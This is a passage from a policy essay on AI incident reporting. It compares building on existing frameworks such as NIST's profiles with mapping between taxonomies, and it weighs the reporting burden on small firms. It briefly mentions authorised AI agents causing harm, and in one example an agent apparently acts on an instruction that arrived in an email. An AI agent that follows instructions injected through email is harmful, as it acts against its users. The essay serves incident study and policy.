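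US government policy also favors building on existing practice. The US AI Action Plan, quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), calls for adding AI to "existing incident response doctrine". NIST says the more than 1,400 comments it received on its draft Cyber AI Profile confirmed a need for practical guidance that builds on existing cybersecurity practice.

Extending an existing framework can still require new categories. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft consider current federal definitions of an incident a poor fit for cases where an authorised agent causes harm. NIST, NSA and CISA had the same difficulty when they tied their practices for agents to specific controls in the existing Cybersecurity Framework, and they had to invent the term "control incident". *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile"* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) records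 that participants in discussions about the profile also raised the need for a consistent AI taxonomy.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues favor keeping several frameworks because they think no single taxonomy can serve research, development, policy and auditing equally well. They prefer translating between taxonomies to converging on one. They connected their own taxonomy to 18 others and graded each match as exact, close, broader, narrower or related. Connecting 18 frameworks to a common reference takes 18 mappings, while connecting them all directly to one another would take 153.

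They would also rather admit a gap than claim a weak match. Of the 12 risk areas in NIST's Generative AI Profile, their taxonomy fully covers seven and partly covers four. It does not cover intellectual property, for which they tell users to find another framework. Admitting gaps is important because a careless mapping can make two schemes look more alike than they are. For example, matching categories by name would link NIST's "misuse" to the EU's "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and OWASP's "tool misuse", although a case can fit one of them and neither of the others.

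Even with careful mappings, errors can build up when people translate through a common reference, because category A may be close to B, and B close to C, while A and C are some distance apart. Mappings also go out of date. The July 2026 version of the Eticas taxonomy shows no match between its category for agents and China's framework, but in September TC260 published a new version of that framework with an appendix on agents.

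The most serious limit of a mapping is that it can't restore facts that nobody recorded. Converting a detailed record to a broad category is easy, but the reverse is often impossible. If an agency has filed 100 incidents under "information security" in NIST's Generative AI Profile, the agency can't use a mapping to work out how many were AI-assisted hacking and how many were attacks on AI systems. It would have to reread the reports, which might not contain the answer.

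This makes the two courses more compatible than they look, because an existing framework could add a few factual fields and keep its own categories. The OECD designed its form to complement national reporting systems. NIST plans to update its incident guidance and is looking at how to collect evidence and share information about incidents. The international standard ISO/IEC 25870 covers the data elements for reporting AI incidents, although NIST describes it as narrow because it concerns only incidents related to harm.

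Even voluntary fields could burden small firms. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to treat NIST's standards as a benchmark for reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to require them. A form with 29 questions could then become compulsory in practice for a firm with no compliance department. ACT, an association of app developers, has warned that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small ones.

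That is a reason to ask a small firm for very little information. Anna's employer could report within a day what the agent sent, who received it, which instruction came just before, and whether a user typed that instruction or it arrived in an email. An investigator with access to the logs could add the intent, the failed component and the broken rules later, and correct them if the first account was wrong.
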